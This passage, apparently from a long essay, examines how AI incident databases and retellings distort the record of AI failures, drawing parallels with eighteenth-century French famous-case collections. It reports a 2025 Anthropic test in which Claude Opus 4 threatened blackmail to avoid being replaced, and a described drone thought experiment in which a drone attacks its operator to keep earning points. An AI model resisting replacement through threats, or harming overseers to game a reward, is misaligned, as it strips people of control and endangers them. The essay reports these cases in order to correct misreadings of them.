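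The subjects of the entries have changed quickly. Chen and colleagues found that reports about robots and self-driving cars stood out between 2015 and 2018. Robots then became less prominent, and by 2019 attention had moved to systems that affect more people, such as predictive policing. After ChatGPT appeared, generative AI became the main subject. Booth reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023, and that incidents with deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined.

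Advances in technology partly explain these changes. Convincing deepfakes were hard to make in 2016 and are now easy, so there must be more of them. But robots did not disappear from shops and streets after 2018, and Chen and colleagues attribute their decline in the database to journalists' changing interests.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) examines the same question in a much larger collection of news reports, which it sorts into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even while the number of reports about it rises. When a theme comes and goes, the pattern seems to reflect changes in news attention more than changes in harm, but the shares alone cannot confirm that.

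In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD also reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising, but not as a proportion of all AI-related events in the news. The number may be rising because people use AI more, which produces both more news and more harm, or because more journalists are now covering AI.

For chatbots and self-harm, the number of database entries can be roughly compared with an outside estimate. Mengesha and colleagues counted the entries about American chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and also estimated how many such conversations took place. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. They multiplied this share by the estimated number of American chatbot users and by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. The result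 was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described what had happened to a particular person. Most of the millions of conversations presumably ended without injury, so nobody would expect a newspaper to report them. But the entries increased sixfold while the estimated harm did not double. The lawsuits and the publicity around the first deaths probably caused part of that growth. The comparison is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and Mengesha and colleagues think the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

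Self-driving cars offer a better test. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports from January 2019 to February 2025 with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in over half of the months.

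The database's monthly counts hardly rose and fell with the collisions, though they would have if it had caught a steady fraction of them. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20, which could easily be chance. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into phases, from no known incidents to a persistent problem. The two series were in the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

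Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a driver in charge. Even so, the peaks in the database came after famous cases: the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the Tempe crash in 2018, and the accident in October 2023 after which the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in California. Several large changes in the number of collisions were not reflected in the database.

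The skew may be strongest for harms that happen slowly and in private. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. A third of the incidents involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through faked nude images, while 79 (6%) involved addiction and compulsive use.

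Jiao and colleagues expect slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion to be undercounted, because these rarely produce an event that somebody could report. They do not conclude that sexual images harm children more than dependence does. Their expectation about undercounting is reasonable, but they cannot test it with their data, which contain only incidents that became public. Every incident came through an adult institution such as a newspaper, court, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

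### Telling outrage apart from its companions

Cases in the databases have often made people angry, but they are also often serious, new and in English, with a victim who could complain publicly. To know how much the anger helped get them recorded, one would have to compare cases that provoked different amounts of anger but are otherwise alike.

Entries usually mention a death or an injury, so they partly show how severe a failure was, but more severe failures do not always cause more outrage. Richards and colleagues describe a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students had reportedly shared faked nude images of more than 30 girls. Parents, lawmakers and newspapers as far away as Britain took up the case, although the police had not recovered any of the images. Richards and colleagues were surprised by how little people responded to harm that governments did with AI, including wrongful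 arrests. A wrongful arrest is at least as serious as a humiliating picture, so severity does not explain the difference in public reaction.

But both kinds of case are in the database. They show that the outrage over a known failure may not match its severity, but they don't show how many equally serious failures never became known. Outrage can also be proportionate. A great deal of anger was reasonable when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started producing sexualised pictures of real women and children on request. One estimate that Booth cites put the number at 6,700 an hour.

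A death also leaves more evidence than a small loss, whether or not anyone is angry. It may lead to an inquest, a police report and a lawsuit, all of which journalists can write about. If deaths are overrepresented in the databases relative to other harms, as the entries about chatbots suggest, outrage may be only a small part of the reason.

Readers can use the dates of the entries to check whether the tenth case of a kind gets less coverage than the first. A drop may mean that the novelty has worn off, but it could also mean that companies have fixed the problem or that people have stopped using the product. Without figures on how much people use each system, readers can't distinguish fading novelty from real improvement.

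Richards and colleagues found that the reports in the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that news-based databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. This language bias is easier to detect than to correct for. Anyone can count the non-English sources in a database, but the database does not show how many failures people wrote about only in Hindi or Portuguese, or did not write about at all. Jiao and colleagues did not record the country of each incident, so their data cannot show even how the recorded incidents are distributed across countries.

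The AI Incident Database lists who suffered the harm, but not whether they had money, a lawyer or a friend at a newspaper. Richards and colleagues made their own classification of the victims and found vulnerable people, such as children, the poor and the elderly, in 34% of incidents. The databases could still overlook most harm to such people, because 34% of the recorded incidents could be a tiny fraction of what happens to them. In Westfield, one of the girls started a website and a charity, and she and her mother met lawmakers in Washington. Most victims could not do that, and an observer cannot tell whether the case became prominent because of the family's efforts, the public's anger or the sexual nature of the images.

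Outrage itself is not recorded anywhere. The number of reports is a poor substitute, for the reasons Richards and colleagues give. One could count angry words in the articles, as Brady and colleagues did with tweets, but journalists write those words after choosing the story, and there are no articles about the stories they turned down.

A proper test would start, as Combs and Slovic did, from a list that does not depend on the news. California's collision reports are probably the closest such list for AI. A researcher could rate each collision for injury, novelty and how blameworthy the company seemed, and then check which ones appeared in the newspapers and the database. The database has at most four incidents a month, and none in most months, so it might take many years of collisions to separate the effect of blame from the effect of injury.

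## What does outrage achieve that a neutral register would not?

Anger skews a record of failures, but it can also push people to do something about them. An official can ignore a database entry for years, but a crowd is much harder to ignore. Some of the best evidence comes from France in the decades after Pitaval's death, when lawyers publicised cases that the courts had not yet decided. Crémery (2015) notes that Pitaval's collection ended just before the half-century when people in France began to identify and describe a "public opinion".

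### Printed briefs

A lawyer's written brief, or *mémoire judiciaire*, was officially for the judges alone, but lawyers could also print and distribute it. Sarah Maza's *Private Lives and Public Affairs* (1993), the main study of these briefs, reports print runs for sensational cases of six to ten thousand copies in the 1770s and as many as twenty thousand in the 1780s. Several people might read each copy, and crowds fought to get new ones outside bookshops and lawyers' houses. Maza's earlier article, *Le Tribunal de la nation* (1987), attributes this popularity partly to the briefs' unusual legal status, which let them escape censorship, and to lawyers sometimes giving them away.

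The lawyers increasingly asked readers to judge a case before the court had ruled, whereas Pitaval had asked them to do so only afterwards. Judging was one of the foundations of the king's power, so this had political implications. Maza argues that the briefs spread the demand for legal reform and helped to create a public that expected to judge its rulers. In the 1770s, a quarrel between a nobleman and a family of commoners could stand for the abuse of power in general. In the 1780s, lawyers used unhappy marriages to discuss the contract between a people and its government.

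They did it with melodrama, casting people as types such as the debauched nobleman, the innocent girl and the sensitive man hounded by enemies. Maza thinks these types help to explain why revolutionaries later found it so easy to demonise nobles, priests and prominent women. After reading a dozen briefs in which great lords lied, a reader would assume the next one was lying too, without waiting for evidence.

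Historians disagree about how much such writing changed. Keith Baker describes public opinion as an abstract authority that politicians invoked without consulting anyone, whereas Maza also sees a real public in the thousands of people who bought the briefs. Roger Chartier warns against treating any text as a direct cause of the Revolution and prefers to ask what made the Revolution conceivable. Historians are also unsure who was behind the outrage. Some lawyers acted from conviction or ambition, and others may have worked for people who wanted a scandal.

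### Calas and Salmon

In October 1761, the family of Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant in Toulouse, found his son Marc-Antoine dead on the ground floor of their house. According to The Marshall Project's *Broken on the Wheel* (2015), the official finding was that he had been "hanged whilst alive, by himself or by others". The family first claimed that somebody had murdered him. History Today's *A Test Case for Tolerance* gives a likely reason: in Toulouse, a horse dragged the bodies of suicides through the streets to the rubbish heap. Rumours then spread that Calas had strangled his son to stop him becoming a Catholic. After their arrest, the family said Marc-Antoine had hanged himself, but the authorities did not believe them. Calas died on the wheel on 10 March 1762, still insisting he was innocent.

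Voltaire, the most famous writer in France, at first suspected that Calas was guilty. Musée protestant's *The Calas affair* describes how he made inquiries and wrote letters to publicise the case. *Dans les coulisses de l'affaire Calas*, a work on Voltaire's Protestant predecessors, describes a memoir he drew on, in which the writer La Beaumelle listed twelve legal faults in the investigation. The king's council annulled the sentence in 1764, and a panel of forty judges cleared Calas the following year. The king gave the family 36,000 livres, and the magistrate who had led the investigation lost his post.

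The campaign cleared a dead man's name and supported his family. Its wider effect is harder to establish. Voltaire made the case the starting point of his *Treatise on Tolerance* in 1763, but French Protestants did not gain the right to register their marriages and births outside the Catholic Church until 1787.

Nobody has established how Marc-Antoine died, and historians still argue about the judges. In a 2013 study summarised by the history blog rodama1789 (2019), Benoît Garnot asks whether the judges knowingly condemned an innocent man, whether witnesses or experts misled them, or whether the fault lay in how courts weighed evidence. Garnot had questioned Voltaire's legal competence in an earlier book. In 1960 the American historian David Bien argued that Toulouse was becoming more tolerant at the time and that the trial was a brief panic. If he was right, the trial is a famous example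 of French religious persecution but a poor guide to how Catholics in Toulouse normally treated their Protestant neighbours.

Marie Salmon was luckier than Calas because her defenders reached her in time. She was about twenty-one and had been a servant to a family in Caen for five days when the grandfather ate her porridge, fell ill and died. The next day, the family and their guests said somebody had poisoned their soup. Salmon had recently turned down a job offer from the prosecutor, apparently because he was trying to seduce her. In April 1782 the court sentenced her to torture and burning.

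On the day set for her execution, Salmon said she was pregnant, as a priest had advised, and this delayed it by two months. The priest and a colleague wrote to Pierre Noël Lecauchois, a lawyer in Rouen, who obtained a stay days before she was due to be executed. He and a Paris lawyer, Jean-François Fournel, then published briefs for the general public. Some of their points were good evidence. For example, the searchers claimed to have found a white powder in Salmon's left pocket, but a childhood injury had disabled her left hand and she never used that pocket. Lecauchois also wrote in her voice and kept reminding readers she was young and tender-hearted. In May 1786 the high court in Paris acquitted her, and a cheering crowd met her outside.

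Publicity probably helped with the acquittal, but the pregnancy claim and a formal petition had saved her life. The high court in Rouen had annulled the verdict in 1785, a year before the two lawyers published their main briefs. The government had abolished the torture of suspects in 1780, while she was still unknown outside her village, and in 1788 it abolished the torture of condemned prisoners, which she had narrowly escaped. Her case became a symbol of a reform movement that was already under way.

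A neutral register of criminal judgments would have listed Calas as a murderer and Salmon as a poisoner. Its editor would have followed the rules, and only people angry enough to doubt the courts would have found the mistakes. But public anger also helped cause both convictions. Rumours against Calas spread in Toulouse before Voltaire wrote his letters, and a crowd at the house in Caen had called for Salmon's arrest.

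### Who answers for an AI failure

Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study how people and companies react after an AI failure. Their data cover all 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, with 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and found that 39% affected the public and 35% affected users. They also noted whether the developer and deployer of each system were known, and read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one report tagged as a "response".

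The editors meant this tag for the company statements they try to collect, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements a company had volunteered, such as a blog post by Microsoft about its racist chatbot Tay. Even in these, the companies did not explain what they would do differently. In the other reports, either companies answered questions from journalists or regulators, often by blaming somebody else, or victims, campaigners and lawmakers reacted.

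Richards and colleagues found that incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when nobody knew whom to blame. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where the same organisation had developed and deployed the system made up almost 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response. By these figures, about 15% of the first group had a tagged response, compared with about 4% of the second.

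Four in five of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Richards and colleagues think the anger grew because the victims had no one to hold responsible, so the victims and their supporters turned to lawmakers. In the Westfield case, parents wrote to one another and then pressed the school for a better answer. The police, the local council and state lawmakers followed, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

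This finding rests on few cases. The 29% is about 14 incidents, and Westfield alone accounts for 21 of the tagged reports. The tags also depend on which articles contributors happened to submit. The study shows that anonymous deepfakes can provoke strong demands for new laws, but not that they usually do.

When companies did respond, their response seemed to depend more on the victim's power and the law than on the harm. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay abused users, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it began an inquiry within a month. In seven of the incidents with responses, users were harmed by a company that had both developed and deployed the system. The authorities held the company to account in three of these, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the companies' responses were mostly insubstantial. Outrage may therefore produce only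 a statement from the company when no law supports it.

Richards and colleagues argue that the record is useful even when it explains nothing about the technology, because it shows what a society will put up with. After crashes of self-driving cars, people usually blame the driver. But when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists asked why the company was allowed to sell an unfinished product. In other incidents, a government agency had harmed the public with a known developer's system, in some cases through wrongful arrests. Richards and colleagues found only one response to these incidents, from the Detroit police. When an expected controversy doesn't arise, it may be because people have come to accept the harm.

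A lack of outrage may also mean that few people heard about the case. But the argument is still a reason to keep a register alongside a curated collection of famous cases. An editor who collects only controversies cannot notice when a failure that might have caused one did not. To notice that, somebody has to list the dull cases too and ask why nobody was angry.

### Two laws that followed famous cases

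The United States' Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar in June 2024, linked it to the case of a 14-year-old girl in Texas. A classmate had spread faked nude pictures of her. By Cruz's account, Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove them and did so only after he intervened. The Westfield student who had campaigned in Washington also supported the bill.

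The removal deadline fits the Texas story so closely that the case very likely influenced it. The rest of the law had precedents. By 2024 nearly every state had a law against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, and in 2022 Congress had given victims a right to sue. The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, when both girls' cases were already well known, but the House let it lapse. It became law only after Melania Trump, the president's wife, backed it the following spring. The cases gave lawmakers a reason that was hard to oppose, but the bill also needed a powerful supporter.

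Richards and colleagues complained that the debate over deepfakes had focused on the perpetrators and ignored the social media companies that help hide them. The Act partly meets this complaint by giving platforms a duty, but it does not make them reveal who posted an image, and it places no duty on the companies whose apps make the pictures. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material. That danger is easy to overlook when the only example is a wronged child.

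California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has a similar history. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had taken his own life after long conversations with one of its chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months later and cited the case, and the mother publicly supported the bill. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. That suit added to the pressure weeks before the final votes, though it came too late to have prompted the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October.

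SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. Despite the outrage, lawmakers removed from the bill a ban on reward techniques that keep users talking and a duty to report how often chatbots brought up suicide. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which had drawn on the same deaths, on children's use of chatbots.

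The deleted reporting duty would have supplied figures that neither the news nor the databases can provide. Starting in July 2027, the final law instead requires companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. That count is useful, but it covers only the cases where a safeguard worked. The families' stories persuaded lawmakers to act against one kind of harm, but the law does not make companies measure it.

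### What the publicity costs

The two families had to make their grief public to get this far. Their lawsuits quoted the boys' private conversations, which anybody can now read. Salmon's fame was a burden too, although it brought her money, a pension and a husband. Crowds gathered in the street to watch her eat dinner, and soldiers had to control the guests at her wedding. A year after her acquittal, a rumour spread that she had poisoned her husband, and Lecauchois had to defend her again.

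Publicity can also harm people whom nobody has proved guilty. Fournel's pamphlet, which no censor had checked, defended Salmon by accusing her employers of framing her for the murder. One royal magistrate recommended charges against them, but his colleagues disagreed. In Westfield, the suspects were schoolchildren, and the police had no images as evidence. The reports may well have been true, since some students and staff said they had seen the pictures. But an editor who named the suspects would be punishing them without a trial.

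Companies can defend themselves better, but they learn from each scandal that candour is risky. OpenAI's statement about suicidal users led to an entry in the AI Incident Database. A rival that has never looked for such users has nothing to publish, so it gets no entry. This may partly explain why Richards and colleagues found only five proper responses, though fear of lawsuits and indifference could also explain it.

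Laws made in response to a famous case may also fit that case too closely, as Schauer would predict. A reminder every three hours makes sense for a teenager who has spent all evening with an invented companion, but it would do little for someone who receives one dangerous answer in five minutes.

### What an editor owes the people in a case

Pitaval compared a condemned criminal to a corpse that surgeons dissect for an anatomy lesson. The comparison makes retelling the case seem harmless, since the subject can no longer be hurt and the audience learns something. It fits poorly even for some of the dead. Calas's conviction stood until 1765, and a collection that presented him as a murderer before then would have hurt his widow and surviving children.

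It suits AI failures even less. The people in these cases are often alive, many are victims, and usually no court has found anyone guilty. The lesson seldom depends on who they are. An engineer can learn from the Westfield case without knowing any student's name, and from a chatbot's dangerous answers without reading everything a dead boy told it.

Leaving out every name would also be wrong, because some people want to be known. Calas's family needed the public to hear his name, and the Westfield student chose to campaign under her own. Where possible, an editor should ask victims or their relatives before naming them, even if they have already agreed to an interview. A collection is permanent, and someone who campaigned at fourteen may not want to be named in it at thirty.

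An editor owes the accused a chance to reply and a plain statement of what nobody has proved. Companies have less claim to privacy than a student or a grieving parent, but the record should be just as accurate about them. An editor could also credit companies that report their own failures, so that silence is not always the safer choice. Pitaval could not recall a volume once he had sold it, but an online editor can change an entry and has no excuse for leaving an accusation as it was after learning that a court has cleared the accused.

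## How do famous cases change as they are retold?

An editor who retells a famous case usually starts from somebody else's version. Pitaval rewrote the lawyers' briefs, later editors rewrote Pitaval, and the teachers and journalists who pass on stories about AI often copy from one another. Scholars can compare the versions in the old collections to see how a case can change as it is retold.

### A murder that never happened

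In August 1697 the Marquis de la Pivardière, who had debts and an unsuccessful army career, came home to his wife's estate in central France. She had learned that he had married an innkeeper's daughter in another town under a false name. They quarrelled in front of their guests, and the next morning he was gone, but his horse, cloak and boots were still there. Rumours spread that his wife, Marguerite Chauvelin, had arranged his murder. The local court arrested two maids, who described the killing in detail and blamed the servants of a neighbouring prior.

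Then a man came forward who said he was Pivardière, and after long inquiries the courts believed him. They cleared Chauvelin and the prior. One maid, Catherine Lemoine, had died in the meantime. The judges had the other, Marguerite Mercier, flogged, branded and banished for giving false evidence. A comedy about the affair drew large audiences in Paris in 1698, before the courts had settled who the man was.

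In one case, two women described a murder that had not taken place, and why they did so is a mystery. Speth (2021), in *Auch Justitia dichtet* ("Justice makes things up too"), compared three German versions of the case: a 1747 translation of Pitaval, Friedrich Schiller's edition and *Der neue Pitaval*.

Pitaval left the mystery unsolved. In his account, Pivardière's lawyer, Nivelle, accused the investigators of inventing the evidence, and even of spattering the blood in the bedroom themselves. Pitaval himself doubted that they had forced the maids to lie, because the court clerk had written down the maids' complaint of being forced. He summarised the maids' stories briefly and wrote that nobody could understand how they had come to tell them. He gave far more space to a speech by the advocate general, Daguesseau, who went through the witnesses, the questions and the handwriting comparisons.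 Daguesseau said that if the man was an impostor after all that, he had deceived the court "according to the rules". Pitaval concluded that judges who cannot be certain can at least follow the correct procedure.

The playwright Schiller published his selection of the cases between 1792 and 1795, working from Richer's rewritten version. In his edition the maids speak in the first person, inside quotation marks. In Pitaval's version Lemoine returns to the house after the killing, but in Schiller's she hears a shot on her way back from buying eggs and arrives in time to see the last stabs. Schiller's narrator also presents as fact the lawyer's accusation that the court officers, who hated the prior's abbey because of old lawsuits, threatened to hang Mercier, and that their clerk threatened to cut off her fingers. Schiller wanted cases like this to reveal the hidden malice in the human heart.

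*Der neue Pitaval* (1843) went back to reported speech but kept the details and added more. Mercier now hears her master's whimpering and death rattle, and she screams. The narrator then objects that this sounds like a novel, and asks why anyone would send a maid out for food at night when there must have been leftovers from the feast. (Speth points out that the errand makes sense within the story, since the killers would have wanted her out of the house.) The narrator says a Prussian court would never have believed her. The editors had made the testimony more lurid, then blamed the French judges for accepting it and drew the lesson that modern Prussian justice was better.

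The direct quotations first appear in Richer's version, about 75 years after the events, where Pitaval had given a summary. Because the later versions contain these quotations and name a culprit, a reader who knew only those versions might think them better sourced than Pitaval's. Richer may have found the quotations in court papers that Pitaval had passed over, or he may have invented them, so an editor should ask where they came from.

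### Reusing and shortening Pitaval

German editors were still retelling this French quarrel after almost 150 years, partly because they could take it from earlier collections. De Doncker (2017), in *Collecting Criminal (Stereo-)Types*, found that later editors tended to select and adapt cases from Pitaval and Richer instead of looking for new ones, which created a canon of famous cases. The same case could still mean different things in different collections. For example, Schiller's edition made the female poisoner a stereotype, while *Der neue Pitaval* divided such women into several types.

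This finding fits Schiller's edition better than *Der neue Pitaval*, which took very few of its cases from the French collection. The first four volumes of *Der neue Pitaval* do, however, include both the Brinvilliers and Pivardière cases.

Other editors shortened the cases. Crémery describes how François Alexandre de Garsault reduced Pitaval's twenty volumes to about 400 pages in 1757, as *Faits des causes célèbres* ("Facts of the famous cases"). Garsault thought readers much preferred a fast-moving story to one that a long-winded author kept interrupting. At that length he had to cut most of the lawyers' arguments, which readers would have needed to judge whether the court was right. In 1784 another abridger, Besdel, kept only the cases in which Pitaval had put his own narrative before the pleadings, and so left out those that Pitaval had kept closest to the lawyers' words.

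By 1833 a compiler could assemble a book of crimes largely from earlier books. Champagnac said on the title page of his *Chronique du crime et de l'innocence* that he had taken his material from old chronicles, court newspapers and the various collections of *causes célèbres*. His motto, "Everything that frightens me amuses me to the utmost," was a line from the playwright Delavigne.

An editor of AI failures would also be tempted to copy the best-known stories because they are already written up, but some of those stories are wrong.

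### Tanks and the weather

Computer science teachers have long told students about an army that trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks in photographs. The network worked perfectly until somebody tried it on new pictures. The photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

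In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of this story and tried to find its source. A BBC documentary included a similar story in November 1991. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart told the story in an article and called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus used almost the same words in a book that year, but left out the word "legend".

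Other people then added details. In the Dreyfus version the sun shone on the tanks. In a 1998 version the tanks were under clouds, and the researchers had locked half of their 200 photographs in a vault for a final test. Its writer admitted that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". In a version told in a lecture at Rice University in 2002, the program controlled robot tanks in the Gulf War, which fired at everything or at nothing. One man remembered that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

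At least one real system looked for tanks in aerial photographs, and Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on it in 1964. They reported no such failure, and Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system had worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The team's preliminary studies had also used a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, so the system may not have been able to make the famous mistake of relying on brightness.

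In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a possible origin of the story. He remembered a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, at which somebody presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks people repeated this suggestion until they took it for a result, and that nobody could contradict them because the Army's reports were secret. This is plausible, but it relies on one man's memory after half a century, and nothing proves that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system.

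Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, gives another reason to doubt the tank story. It lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts of the time, yet nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to say what happened. This doesn't prove that no army ever made the mistake, but an editor who wants to teach the lesson would do better to use a less funny example that readers can check. In 2011 Torralba and Efros took a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of pictures and tested it on another collection. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%.

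### Facebook's chatbots

The story of Facebook's chatbots developed in about six weeks, compared with decades for the tank story. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), Facebook described the research in a blog post on 14 June 2017 and in a paper two days later. The researchers had trained chatbots to bargain over how to divide a set of objects. The bots learned tactics such as pretending to want a worthless item so that they could later give it up in exchange for one they valued.

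When the bots practised bargaining with each other, their English sometimes became ungrammatical. Fortune (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the settings and continued their work.

On 14 July the website Co.Design published an article on whether people should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. By the end of the month, journalists were reporting that Facebook had done so. In *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, Gadgets 360 reported that the company had acted because "things got out of hand". It also connected the event with Elon Musk's public disagreement with Mark Zuckerberg a few days earlier about the dangers of AI. An Australian television channel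 spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The odd dialogue and the change of settings were real, but journalists added the alarm and the emergency shutdown. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected the story on 1 August, while it was still spreading. The false version seems to have persisted, since Fortune was still explaining in February 2026 that "none of that was true". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine he saw parallels with people's reactions to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

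### Tests that people retell as events

The story of the killer drone was already wrong when it was first published. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater's report for the society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, said he had described a "simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, but only with a human operator's permission. According to the report, when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator so that it could keep earning points.

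News reports had not exaggerated what Hamilton said. Verdict quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "It killed the operator." The Irish Times (2023) described a virtual test staged by the US military and attributed the claim to an official. According to Gizmodo, the society later told the website Motherboard that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied the story, according to Verdict.

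An editor who went back to the earliest report would therefore have found a senior officer, responsible for this kind of testing, describing a test that never took place. To catch the error, the editor would have had to ask for a record of the test, such as its date or the name of the system.

Sometimes a retelling turns a deliberate test into an accident. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad program that used snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs, to see whether people would notice the fault when given an explanation of the program's decisions. Branwen found that a blogger was presenting it a year later as a network that had unexpectedly learned the wrong thing.

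A test that Anthropic described in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, is easy to misreport in a similar way. Researchers at the company gave the model emails about an invented firm. From these it could learn that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers designed the test so that the model could do little except accept being replaced or threaten to reveal the affair, and it often made the threat. TechCrunch ran a headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". TechCrunch explained in the article that this was a test, but anyone who repeated only the headline would be describing a threat against real engineers. The finding deserves attention because the model did write the threats, but the engineer was fictional and nobody was harmed.

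### The school in Minab

An editor may have to write about a recent case while the facts are still in dispute. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Reports put the number of dead between 150 and 175, most of them children.

The accounts of what went wrong have changed several times. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) describes how military investigators reached a preliminary finding in March that the United States had carried out the strike, which President Trump had blamed on Iran. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published its account that month, US Central Command was refusing to say whether AI had played a part.

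In July, three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings that their target information was years out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for preparing targets. If so, the software may have flagged the problem and people may have overridden the warnings.

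In September Bloomberg published an investigation that relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, had recommended the site as a target.

Some retellings simplified the story immediately. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives only one cause, though the article mentions them all. The French headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* likewise names Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, though the summary beneath it lists AI as one of several contributing factors. heise online's *UN* (2026) was more careful, separating the United Nations' findings of outdated target data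 and a war crime from the link to Palantir, which it attributed to Bloomberg.

Maven combines data from satellites, drones, sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It would therefore not be surprising if Maven was used in the Minab strike, but its use alone would not show that it caused the mistake. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets itself.

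Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Even if a human did, that would not settle what AI contributed, because the person could have approved a computer's suggestion without checking it.

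No published inquiry has yet established:

- whether Maven picked out the school by itself or passed on outdated information that people had entered
- whether anyone used Claude in preparing this target
- whether those who approved the strike saw the warnings, and how long they spent checking
- whether officers working without AI would have chosen the same target

The Pentagon may already have the answers. Lawmakers have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to KEYT. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered demands in July for its release. The Pentagon still had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

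### What an editor should check

The editor's first job is to find the earliest document and compare it with the best-known version. Any detail that appears only in later versions needs its own source, especially a quotation, a number or a motive. If the earliest source that can be found is a book that names no project, place or date, as with the tank story, the editor should either call the story a legend or leave it out.

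The editor also needs to know whether the event happened in ordinary use, happened in a test, or was only imagined. If it happened in a test, the editor needs to find out who ran the test, on which system, and how much of the situation the testers had invented. A summary of a talk is not enough to establish this, even when the speaker is in charge of testing.

The next question is who says that AI played a part, and how they know. Many of the claims about AI in Minab depend on Bloomberg's investigation. Dozens of articles may depend on a single investigation in this way, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The people who do know often have their own interests to protect. A commander and the company that sold the software, for example, may each prefer to blame the other.

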